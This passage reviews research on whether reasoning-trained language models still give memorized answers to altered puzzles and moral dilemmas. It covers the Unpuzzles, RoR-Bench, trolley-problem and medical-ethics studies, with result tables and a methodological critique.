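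DeepSeek's program checks the final answer, not the working, so every word in a correct response gets the same advantage, including words in useless or mistaken steps. A correct solution that the model recites from memory gets the same reward as one that it works out. If all eight responses to a problem are correct, they all have an advantage of zero, so the problem has no effect on the model apart from the penalty for drifting. A classic riddle that the model always answers correctly from memory would therefore neither strengthen nor weaken its habit of reciting.

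DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero with this method alone. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high school mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to more than 70% during training. Its traces also got longer, and it began to go back over its earlier steps. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) quotes that models pick up strategies for "going back and forth to figure things out" without anyone teaching them directly.

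DeepSeek trained R1 on worked examples before the reinforcement learning, and later on other material, including ordinary writing. A difference between V3 and R1 is therefore good evidence about the combined effect of all this training, but weaker evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

### Reasons to expect fewer recitation errors

A chat model usually starts answering immediately, and if its first sentence gives the famous solution, the rest of the reply tends to support it. cpldcpu saw some chat models switch back and forth between the original puzzle's solution and the altered puzzle's solution within one reply. A reasoning model can do this in its trace and settle on one solution before the user sees an answer.

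A trace also changes the text just before the answer. A model that has written "the five people are already dead" a few lines earlier is no longer continuing the familiar words of the trolley problem. The experiments with GPT-Neo had shown that models reproduce memorized passages more often after a longer stretch of the original text. Restating the problem in new words interrupts that stretch.

Reasoning training should encourage such restatements and checks where they lead to more correct answers. Most math and programming problems are not famous, so a model cannot solve many of them by reciting memorized answers. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) contrasts training that only reduces errors in predicting text with training that also maximizes a reward. A memorized answer may predict web text very well, but it earns no reward if it is wrong.

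### Reasons to expect them to continue

Training problems need answers that a program can check, so developers have good reason to choose well-posed problems. When one of these looks like a famous puzzle, it usually is that puzzle, and the famous answer is correct. A reward that grades answers accurately can therefore still favor reciting the famous answer over working the problem out. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1% of the famous-looking problems in training are altered, and that a model working from scratch gets 95% of all of them right. Reciting would get 99% right, and working from scratch would score higher only if more than 5% of the problems were altered.

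If every training problem has a solution, a model is never rewarded for saying that a problem is impossible, so training encourages it to give an answer even when there isn't one. This could affect responses to the puzzle that asks for 4 liters using a 6-liter and a 12-liter jug, which is impossible because those jugs can only measure multiples of 6 liters.

*A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024) gives some support to both sides. It identifies six patterns in o1's work on mathematics, programming and commonsense questions, the main two being dividing a problem into parts and refining an earlier attempt. One of the others is emphasizing the constraints in the question, which should help a model take account of a changed detail. Another is method reuse, which saves effort by applying the known solution to a problem the model recognizes as a classic, but causes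 a recitation error if the problem has been altered.

### *Misguided Attention* after o1

By version 0.2, in November 2024, cpldcpu had concluded that models were getting steadily better at the altered prompts. The biggest improvement had come with o1, which cpldcpu attributed to the model's internal reasoning, because it lets the model correct earlier mistakes.

The January 2025 release, version 0.3, repeats that assessment, and a small revision to the notes fits with it. In November, cpldcpu had written that no model had given a proper response to the 4-liter puzzle, but in January wrote that most models tried various ways of filling and emptying the jugs without first checking whether the task was possible. "Most" suggests that a few had begun to get it right.

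The new release also added 23 prompts. In one, the speaker has stolen a bat and a ball that together cost $1.10, with the bat costing $1 more than the ball, and asks what he paid for the ball. The answer to the original puzzle is five cents, but here it is nothing, because he stole the ball. Another prompt alters the puzzle about a pond where the number of lotus flowers doubles every day until they fill the pond on the last day, so that it is half full the day before. Here the number grows by two a day, from two flowers on day 1 to a full pond on day 40. The pond is half full on day 20, but a model that recites the original solution will answer day 39.

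Version 0.3 has so many additions that its scores are not comparable with scores on version 0.2. cpldcpu tags each release for this reason, and scores the models on a subset of the prompts. The collection has no matching set of original problems, only links to explanations of some of them, so nobody can use it to calculate a paired gap between original and altered versions.

Informal evidence on Williams and Huckle's questions suggests a similar improvement. *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong and The problem with Multiturn conversations* (2025), a blog post from the UCSF NeuroAI Lab, reports that most models without reasoning training still struggled with many of the questions a year later. Its criticism of the reasoning models was that they took too long to answer.

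### Reasoning models on the Alice problems

In the 2026 version of the Alice study, Nezhurina and colleagues measured how the reasoning models did on three newer forms of the problem, because the original might have leaked. The simplest, AIW Friends, replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends and has six variations. The other two are harder, one involving a larger family and the other overlapping circles of colleagues.

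Reasoning models did much better than conventional ones. The largest conventional models averaged well below 20% on the three newer problems, while most of the larger reasoning models averaged between 30% and 60%. R1 clearly outscored DeepSeek V3, which is the same size.

R1's accuracy on AIW Friends still differed widely from one variation to the next. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were steadier and averaged above 70% on the three problems, but the researchers could not rule out that these models had seen similar problems in training.

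High scores on hard mathematics did not guarantee high scores on AIW Friends, as these results show:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIW Friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 70.0% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 52.9% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 41.7% | 15.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 10.7% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 0.3% |

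The distilled models are smaller models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning traces. The top scorer, s1.1-32B, was also trained this way, on a small number of traces unrelated to Alice, and had no reinforcement learning of its own. On this test, much of the benefit of reasoning training seems to come from writing out long reasoning, which a model can also learn to do by imitation.

Size had no clear effect among the distilled models. The larger Llama did far better than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen did worse than the smaller one, scoring only 0.3%. Random slips would rarely produce such a low score on a problem this easy. The model seems to have made the same mistake nearly every time, perhaps by misreading the question.

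These results support part of the case for reasoning training, since models that wrote out their working did much better on a simple problem that far larger models had failed. They provide little evidence about recitation errors, because AIW Friends has no famous answer for a model to recite.

### Whether o1 still favored likely text

Reasoning training is added to next-word prediction, and a model may keep some habits it learned from prediction. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) looked for such habits in o1-preview. In 2023 they had found that earlier models did better when the correct answer was likely text, even in tasks where likelihood should make no difference. They called these habits "embers of autoregression", after the technical name for next-word prediction.

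One task was to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". The procedure is the same whether the message is ordinary or odd, but o1-preview decoded 92% of the messages in the most probable group and only 47% in the least probable. It showed the same tendency in three other tasks: decoding Pig Latin, reversing a list of words, and swapping certain words with the ones before them. The model also wrote more working when the answer was improbable.

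They then compared common tasks with rare variants, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. This part of the study comes closest to testing altered problems, because a small change makes the usual procedure wrong. The five earlier models were much less accurate on the rare variants of at least some tasks. On the same tests, o1-preview did about equally well on both versions, scoring 100% on ordinary acronyms and 99.9% on second-letter ones.

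Differences are hard to see when scores are that close to 100%, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. In one, the model had to sort words that all began with the letter *i*, and it now did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. In the other, it had to decode messages whose letters had been shifted by 13 places, which is common online, or by 12, which is rare. Accuracy was similar for both shifts when the hidden message was very probable, but lower for the rare shift when the message was less probable.

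On two of the five tasks, acronyms and shift ciphers, o1-preview also used far more tokens on the rare variant than on the common one, even where its accuracy was almost the same. The extra reasoning may have kept its accuracy up, but OpenAI hides o1's reasoning traces from users, so the researchers could count the tokens but not read them.

They suggest two ways the preference for likely text could still affect a reasoning model. The model writes its trace one word at a time, so the trace may drift towards familiar wording. And if the model weighs several lines of reasoning against each other, it may favor the one with the more familiar answer because that answer seems more plausible. In either case, the model could end up using its trace to justify a memorized answer. The study did not test these explanations, and it covered only one reasoning model, o1, on a selection of the earlier tasks,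 partly because o1 was expensive to run.

Models are more likely to recite a memorized answer to an altered riddle than to these tasks, for two reasons. McCoy and colleagues told the model to use the second letter or a shift of 12, whereas the change in an altered riddle is easy to miss in the familiar text. The surgeon riddle also has a well-known answer that the model could recite instead of the correct one, while an improbable message in a cipher has no single famous alternative. The near-perfect scores on rare variants may therefore overstate how well o1 could handle altered problems. Tests with unannounced changes soon followed, including altered medical ethics cases for o1 and the Unpuzzles dataset by Malek and colleagues.

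## Altered moral dilemmas and reasoning models, 2024 to 2026

Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2024), a group of doctors, gave several models well-known puzzles and medical ethics cases with a twist that removed the difficulty. They posted their results, *ChatGPT-o1 and the Pitfalls of Familiar Reasoning in Medical Ethics*, on September 27, 2024, about two weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. The new model recognized the twist in only a few cases.

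### Medical cases with the conflict removed

Their surgeon riddle changes more of the original than Goodside's version does. In theirs, only the boy is in the accident, his father is the surgeon and his mother is a social worker. The models still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, which contradicts the prompt's description of both parents.

The ethics cases are altered in the same way. In some, the patient has already disclosed the information whose privacy is usually in dispute. In others, the parents have already consented to their child's treatment. The models still discussed the standard conflicts as if they were unresolved.

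Mount Sinai describes one of these cases in more detail. In the original dilemma, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life, and the doctors must decide whether to overrule them. In the altered version, the parents have already agreed to the transfusion. Many models still recommended overriding the refusal. This is a clear recitation error, because the advice depends on a fact that the prompt contradicts.

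Soffer and colleagues interpret the errors using Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. OpenAI designed o1 to do more slow thinking. The researchers suggest that even a model trained this way may default to sequences that were very common in its training text, such as clichéd puzzles and familiar ethical dilemmas. They cite the Inverse Scaling Prize paper in support.

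The paper calls o1's improvement over its predecessors "limited". The tested model must have been o1-preview or o1-mini, since OpenAI did not release the full o1 until December 2024.

### How much weight the medical study can bear

The journal version appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2025, and its title no longer mentions o1. A critical commentary in Mind Matters, *Chatbots Flunk at Resolving Medical Ethics Dilemmas*, quotes the paper's description of its tests. The researchers ran each question ten times on seven models, and supplementary tables break down the mistakes by model and question.

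If a model succeeds in seven of ten runs, its true success rate on that question could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%. More runs would narrow this range, but finding out how the model does on other altered dilemmas would take more questions.

The choice of examples is a bigger problem. In the passage that Mind Matters quotes, the researchers describe the examples in their main table as ones "where LLMs struggled". Such examples show that the error occurs, but not how common it is.

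Comparing o1 with older models is also difficult if researchers keep only the questions that the older models fail. The older models will then score badly partly because of that selection. A new model that is no better overall will tend to score higher, because the questions weren't chosen for its failures. A real improvement can also be hard to detect with only a few questions. The finding of "limited improvement" is therefore weak evidence about the size of o1's gain, but good evidence that o1 still made recitation errors.

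The published descriptions also give no results for the original cases, so performance on the original and altered versions can't be compared. This hardly matters for the surgeon riddle, because the wrong answer is the famous answer to the original riddle. It matters more for the ethics cases, where a long discussion of consent could also come from a general tendency to answer medical questions cautiously and thoroughly.

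### Trolleys with nobody to save

cpldcpu's notes on the trolley problem with five dead people credit only GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo with solving it, and give no result for o1. Reasoning training is therefore not necessary for noticing the word "dead".

*Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives item-by-item results for later models on a different set of trolley problems. The researchers used 27 scenarios from *Absurd Trolley Problems*, an online game in which millions of people have voted. They told each model that it was an ethics expert and had to answer yes or no, with an explanation. In two of the scenarios, nobody would die whatever the model chose. The table compares these two with the classic dilemma. Some models appear in both the reasoning and non-reasoning groups because the researchers tested them in two modes.

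| On the track ahead | Human voters who pulled | Reasoning group (9) | Non-reasoning group (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people, with one on the other track | 73% | All pulled | All pulled |
| Nothing; the scenario is a prank | 65% | None pulled | None pulled |
| Three empty trolleys | 77% | All pulled | All pulled except DeepSeek V3 |

The reasoning group includes o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. No model in either group pulled the lever when the track was empty, so this scenario provides no evidence that reasoning training helps. It may be too easy, since it doesn't mention five people or anyone on a side track.

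The groups differed only on the scenario with empty trolleys. A crash would cause massive economic damage, and the printed scenario mentions no downside to pulling the lever, so pulling looks like the better choice. R1 pulled it and V3 did not. But pulling is also the usual answer to the classic dilemma, so a model could get this scenario right by repeating that answer from memory.

The study collected 3,780 responses across 14 models, 27 scenarios and ten ethical framings, which comes to one response per combination, so R1's and V3's answers to the same prompt could differ by chance. Some of the scenarios are also confusing as printed. In one, a trolley is heading towards one man and the player can pull the lever, "killing him instead of five". If the models saw that wording, it is unclear what their answers mean.

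### Whether reasoning makes models more utilitarian

Researchers need to know how a model answers the original dilemma to interpret its answer to an altered version. The original has no agreed answer, but a model may favor one side. If reasoning training changes which side it favors, its answers to altered versions could also change, even if the model is no better at noticing details.

In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) tested whether o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, gives more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o. Utilitarianism judges an action by its overall consequences, so it generally favors sacrificing one person to save five. Some psychologists, notably Joshua Greene, associate utilitarian judgments in people with cool deliberation, and Pfeffer and colleagues wondered whether models that deliberate more would also make more of these judgments.

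The study used the trolley problem and the footbridge dilemma. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path, which most people find harder to accept than pulling a lever. The trolley prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and asked for a yes or no and the number of people who would die. The footbridge prompt had the same form. Each model received each prompt 1,000 times.

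| Dilemma and model | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Trolley, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Footbridge, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

Pfeffer and colleagues think content restrictions on violence caused most of the refusals. Excluding refusals raises o1-mini's yes rate on the footbridge dilemma to about 60%. They conclude that ChatGPT had become decisively more utilitarian, and ask whether counting lives is easier than respecting individual rights for models that are stronger at logic. They acknowledge that they used only one wording of each dilemma and models from one company.

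The shift may also be specific to o1-mini. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* gave many models choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. The full o1 followed much the same pattern as GPT-4o, but o1-mini scored about 1.0 on a scale where 1 means always sparing the larger group, compared with about 0.7 for the family in general. The paper attributes such differences to model size. Both o1 and o1-mini are reasoning models, so reasoning training alone does not explain why o1-mini favored the larger group so strongly.

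### The replication and the words "Should I"

Himmelreich repeated the experiment in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (March 2026). OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so he tested two later reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, along with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. With the original prompts, the reasoning models again answered yes more often than GPT-4o. But GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, answered yes to the trolley problem 99% of the time.

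Himmelreich then tried other wordings, sending each model 100 requests per wording. One reversed the order of "Yes or No". Another described the dilemma instead of just naming it. A third replaced "Should I pull the lever?" with "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" The table gives the percentage of yes answers for all wordings except the one with the reversed order.

| Model | Trolley: original | Trolley: described | Trolley: "permissible" | Footbridge: original | Footbridge: described | Footbridge: "permissible" |
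|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

Either change of wording removes the difference between GPT-4o and the reasoning models on the trolley problem. With the original prompt, GPT-4o said yes 14% of the time, said no 17%, refused 21%, and gave no clear answer 48%. Himmelreich argues that a question starting with "Should I" is a request for advice and so triggers safety behavior, which hides a utilitarian default that GPT-4o shares with the other models.

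The results support his broader point that the low yes rate did not come from a commitment to individual rights. They are less clear about what did cause it. The version that described the dilemma replaced only the opening words, so it presumably still asked "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o said yes every time. Asking for advice seems to have lowered the yes rate only when the prompt named the dilemma without describing it.

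Refusals and evasions also explain only part of the difference, because the new wordings changed which side GPT-4o took as well as how often it took one. Only 14 of its 31 clear answers to the original prompt were yes (45%), so a researcher who discarded all the other replies would conclude that the model was about evenly split.

The word "permissible" also changes the question, because a person can believe that pulling the lever is permissible without believing that anyone should do it. This could be why GPT-4o-mini approved of pushing the man off the footbridge 92% of the time under that wording and almost never under the other wordings. But the model's answers are odd in general. In another test, it answered yes to the trolley problem even when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "Yes" and "No". Its perfect utilitarian score on that problem may partly reflect a preference for the word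 "Yes", which makes it a poor counterexample to the claim that reasoning matters.

The footbridge results partly support the original finding. When the prompt described the case, o3-mini answered yes 71% of the time and o3 43%, while the other two models never did. With the "permissible" wording, however, the two reasoning models were 44 points apart, so reasoning training does not move models towards a single position.

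### Comparing models on dilemmas

A comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models needs separate figures for yes, no, unclear answers and refusals, because refusals can make a model look less utilitarian than it is. Suppose two models say yes to pulling the lever whenever they give a clear answer, but one always answers clearly and the other refuses 60% of the time. Their yes rates would be 100% and 40%, even though their clear answers were the same. A new reasoning model usually also has different safety training, so it may refuse more or less often for reasons unrelated to how it reasons.

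Studies also need to test several wordings, because excluding refusals would not have made the original trolley result reliable. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg similarly found that the way researchers presented the options had distorted earlier results, and that models' answers were highly sensitive to prompt format.

The test date can also affect results. Himmelreich sent GPT-4o the original trolley prompt 1,000 times on March 5 and 100 times on March 14, using the same version of the model. The yes rate fell from 30.3% to 14%, far more than chance would explain. He suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters, which operate outside the model, but could not confirm it. Comparing GPT-4o on one of those dates with a reasoning model on the other would have mixed this change with the difference between the models.

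All of this applies to altered dilemmas. If a model refuses to discuss a trolley problem in which the five people are already dead, its response is neither a recitation error nor a correct answer.

Results on the original trolley problem make it less likely that a model leaves the lever alone because it refuses on principle to kill anyone. All four of Himmelreich's models answered yes at least 94% of the time when the prompt described the dilemma. In *AI Roundtable Poll*, an informal poll by the AI company Opper, all 50 models pulled the lever when the prompt described the original dilemma and demanded a yes or no. If a model nearly always pulls the lever for five living people and leaves it alone for five dead ones, it has probably detected the difference. This makes GPT-4o's success in cpldcpu's notes more convincing, although the tests used different wordings and were run more than a year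 apart.

### Marking answers to altered dilemmas

In the transfusion case, as in the altered trolley problem, the right action does not prove that the model noticed the change. The usual advice in the original is to give the child blood despite the parents' refusal. In the altered version, the doctors should give the child blood because the parents have agreed. These invented replies show how the action and the reasons can come apart:

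| Invented reply | Right action? | Noticed the consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a court to overrule the parents before giving blood. | No | No |
| Give blood, because the child's life outweighs the parents' objection. | Yes | No |
| Give blood, because the parents have agreed. | Yes | Yes |
| The parents have agreed, but doctors must still weigh religious freedom against the child's welfare. | Unclear | Yes |

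The last reply is the hardest to mark. The model detected the change but still discusses a dilemma that the parents' consent has resolved. Graders could count this as an error or as harmless background, depending on how strict they are. A reply that also explained what to do if the parents changed their minds might even be useful to a doctor. Two studies that treated this kind of answer differently could report quite different error rates for the same replies.

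*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) proposes recording a model's reasoning separately from its decision, because a model can reach a seemingly appropriate decision through flawed reasoning and then fail on other cases. For reasoning models, the paper uses the reasoning trace. In altered dilemmas, a grader could check whether the trace mentions the change, if the trace is not hidden, as it is in o1.

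A model's explanation can also contradict its answer. Ding and colleagues found this in 8% of responses when the prompt gave no ethical theory and in 14% when it told models to follow duty-based ethics. A grader who read only the answers and one who read only the explanations would disagree about these responses.

Some changes also leave a real moral question or introduce a new one. If the patient in a confidentiality case has already disclosed the information, the doctor may still need to check that the right person received it. If parents consent to a transfusion but their teenage child objects, there is still a conflict, now over the child's objection. Even when the surgeon riddle makes the father's identity clear, it is reasonable to discuss whether a surgeon should operate on his own son if the prompt asks what he should do. A fair test needs a question narrow enough to exclude such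 discussions, or a scoring guide that accepts them.

Public opinion is an unreliable standard for judging models' answers. In the prank scenario, 65% of voters pulled a lever that saved nobody, presumably because they found it funny. Every model refused to pull it, which counts as a failure if the majority vote is the standard. A panel of people told to judge the case seriously, like the raters Albrecht and colleagues used for their reworded scenarios, would be a better check.

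Researchers cannot calculate the paired gap for a true dilemma, because the original has no correct answer against which to measure accuracy. They can instead compare how often a model chooses a given action in each version. If it pulls the lever in 98% of attempts when the five people are alive and 10% when they are dead, the word "dead" has a large effect. A drop to only 90% would mean the word has little effect.

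### Systematic evidence and anecdotes

Most of the systematic evidence concerns the original dilemmas. Pfeffer and colleagues and Himmelreich collected 15,200 answers in total, all to the trolley problem or the footbridge dilemma. These answers show how much a model's stated position depends on wording, but they do not measure recitation errors.

Evidence on altered dilemmas is much more limited. Soffer and colleagues' journal study is the most systematic and collected 70 answers to each question across seven models, but its examples are too few and too selective to give a general error rate. Ding and colleagues tested many models with a consistent procedure, but only a couple of their scenarios remove the victims, and each model answered once per framing. cpldcpu's notes on the trolley problem with already-dead victims are anecdotal. This evidence shows that an early reasoning model made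 recitation errors on moral cases, but it is not enough to estimate how much reasoning training reduced them.

A better test would use several dozen dilemmas, each with an altered version that has a clearly correct response. It would word each dilemma in several ways, run the same model with its thinking mode on and off during the same period, and have graders mark the action and the reasons separately. None of these studies did all of this.

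## How large the improvement was in the paired tests of 2025

In 2025, three research groups published Unpuzzles, RoR-Bench and Phantom Recall, sets of altered puzzles large enough to measure how often models make recitation errors. GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training, solved between 20% and 30% of the altered puzzles in each set. Reasoning models scored from 23% to 74%, and the score depended more on the test than on the model.

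### Unpuzzles

Malek and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, collected 97 well-known puzzles and made a small edit to each, meant to make the answer obvious. In one original, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third switches every third one between open and closed, and so on, which leaves 10 lockers open. The altered version stops after the second person, so 50 are open, but Google's Gemini answered 10 to both.

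The instructions for these edits required writers to check that large models still fell back on the original solution, and to try a different edit if they didn't. If the writers followed this rule, each altered puzzle was one that at least one model had already got wrong. Selecting puzzles this way makes later models look better by comparison, as may have happened in the medical study by Soffer and colleagues.

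Four of the ten models in the main comparison are reasoning models: o1, o3, R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Model | Original | Altered | Paired gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 61.9 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 55.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 27.8% | 36.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0% | 34.0% | 34.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4% | 38.1% | 40.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 77.3% | 48.5% | 28.8 |
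| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 27.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 30.9 |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 13.4 |

These gaps differ from those stated in the paper's text. Malek and colleagues give the smallest gap as 9.1 points, for o3, and the largest as 54, for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the accuracies they report give gaps of 13.4 and 61.9 points.

All four reasoning models beat all six of the others on the altered puzzles, and o1's gap was less than half of GPT-4o's. But newer models also improved on older ones without writing a reasoning trace. Accuracy rose by 20.7 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off, and by 20.6 points from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of o1's 40.2-point lead over GPT-4o could also be general progress, although the two versions came out only four months apart.

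### How many of the errors were recitation

A wrong answer to an altered puzzle isn't always a recitation error, so four people also checked the solutions for what Malek and colleagues call context corruption. Context corruption is any assumption or reasoning step that comes from the original puzzle or its solution and doesn't belong in the altered one. A solution can contain it and still reach the right answer.

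In the altered version of the chameleon puzzle from the first section, for example, there are 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. Instead of pairing them off, o1 used the kind of remainder argument that solves the original puzzle. Its argument used the number of purple chameleons plus twice the number of yellow ones, a sum whose remainder after division by three doesn't change when chameleons meet. The sum starts at 15 + 30 = 45, which has remainder 0. It would be 47 (remainder 2) if all 47 chameleons were purple, 94 (remainder 1) if they were all yellow, and 0 (remainder 0) if they were all maroon.

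Only the all-maroon outcome matches the starting remainder, so o1 concluded that the chameleons can all turn maroon. This is true, but o1 showed only that remainders don't rule it out, and didn't show that some series of meetings leads to it. The graders marked only final answers, so o1 got credit. Gemini 1.5 Pro also started with remainders but got the answer wrong.

In the most extreme cases, which Malek and colleagues call "delirium", the model repeats the original puzzle's solution almost exactly and gets the altered version wrong. One example is the Linda problem, which describes a politically active woman and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Bank teller is correct, because adding a condition can never make something more likely. The altered version states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then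 asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the movement. o1 gave the explanation for the original and wrongly chose bank teller. In another case, o1 copied the solution to an unrelated puzzle that also involved socks.

The next table combines the counts of context corruption with the accuracies above. It leaves out o3 and R1 because they often gave only a final answer, so the graders couldn't check their reasoning.

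| Model | Wrong answers (of 97) | With context corruption | Near-copies of the original solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80 | 73 (91%) | 40 (50%) |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 63 (81%) | 31 (40%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 50 | 37 (74%) | 14 (28%) |
| o1 | 39 | 32 (82%) | 22 (56%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 | 30 (83%) | 20 (56%) |

o1 made half as many errors as GPT-4o, but about the same share of them contained material from the original puzzle, and a larger share were near-copies of its solution. So on this test the reasoning models made fewer recitation errors, but recitation remained the main way they went wrong.

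### The same logic in a different story

For 64 of the altered puzzles, the researchers had o1 and a Gemini Flash model write a version with the same logic in a new setting, which people then checked and sometimes edited. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. Whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. Each Spurs fan can meet an Arsenal fan, which leaves only Chelsea fans. The answer to each of the 64 puzzles is a number or a category, so a program can mark them.

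| Model | Original | Altered | Same logic, different story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 41% | 50% |

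Every model did better when the story changed, with gains from 5 points (o3) to 19 points (GPT-4o). Since the logic was the same, some failures on the altered puzzles must come from those puzzles' resemblance to the originals.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The researchers kept a new version only if the model that wrote it could also solve it, which probably makes these versions easier than a fair sample and inflates the improvement. On the other hand, a new story doesn't remove every resemblance to the original puzzle. A puzzle about fans who switch teams in pairs still has the structure of the chameleon puzzle, so a model may apply the old argument. This could be why o1 scored only 59% on supposedly trivial puzzles, some of which it had written and solved itself.

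### Close relatives on the 64 puzzles

On the 64 puzzles, o1 beat GPT-4o by 50% to 33%, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did worse than plain Gemini 2.0 Flash by the same margin, 36% to 53%. Malek and colleagues still include Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking among the thinking models that they say did better on the altered puzzles, though it isn't in their main table of accuracies.

If each model answered each puzzle once, a 17-point difference on 64 puzzles is about twice its standard error. Chance alone probably doesn't explain either result, but both are uncertain, and there is no good reason to accept only the one that favors reasoning training. Flash Thinking was an experimental release, so it may have had problems unrelated to reasoning.

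o1's advantage also looks different once the originals are included. It beat GPT-4o by 19 points on the original versions of these 64 puzzles, slightly more than on the altered ones, so its paired gap was 27 points and GPT-4o's was 25. o1 was better at both kinds of puzzle, but no less dependent on the familiar wording. On all 97 puzzles, its gap was less than half of GPT-4o's. The two tables can't come from the same answers and marking, because 33% of 64 is 21 puzzles and GPT-4o got only 19 right in the full set. Scores from one table are therefore not comparable with scores from the other.

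Thinking models tend to do better. o3 and R1 came first and second on these altered puzzles as well, and o3's gap disappeared. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 55% with thinking off, matching Gemini 2.5 Pro and beating o1.

### RoR-Bench

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found much less benefit from reasoning training. Its Chinese-language test, RoR-Bench, has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems, mostly at elementary school level. Seventeen native speakers collected the originals from brain-teaser blogs and children's puzzle books, then altered them so that the solution needs a different method. They could not change only the numbers. Six moderators checked the pairs.

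One problem concerns a boat that travels at 15 km/h in still water. It sails downstream for 8 hours with a current of 3 km/h, and the question is how long the return trip takes. The boat covers 18 × 8 = 144 km and returns at 12 km/h, which takes 12 hours. In the altered version the boat drifts downstream, so it covers only 3 × 8 = 24 km and needs 2 hours to return. In an early version of the paper by Yan and colleagues, o1's answer to English translations of both versions is 12 hours.

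The researchers tested 23 models on the text problems, two of them with thinking both on and off. Each model answered every problem five times. Accuracy was on average 52 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. Five models, including R1 and o3-mini, lost more than 60 points. Repeated attempts helped only a little, as R1 failed all five times on 65% of the altered problems.

The table lists four pairs of related models, with the reasoning version second in each pair. The last column covers the 32 altered problems that have no solution, where the correct response is to say so.

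| Model | Original | Altered | Paired gap (points) | Unsolvable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 21.3% | 51.6 | 5.6% |
| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 56.2 | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 71.9% | 18.7% | 53.2 | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 63.8 | 3.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 77.3% | 26.8% | 50.5 | 10.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 80.0% | 25.1% | 54.9 | 2.5% |
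| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking off | 73.7% | 21.4% | 52.3 | 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking on | 81.9% | 23.8% | 58.1 | 4.4% |

In all four pairs, the reasoning version had the larger paired gap. It scored 3 to 15 points higher on the original problems, but on the altered ones it ranged from 2 points lower to 9 points higher. This is the opposite of the Unpuzzles result, where o1 had a much smaller gap between its two accuracies than GPT-4o did.

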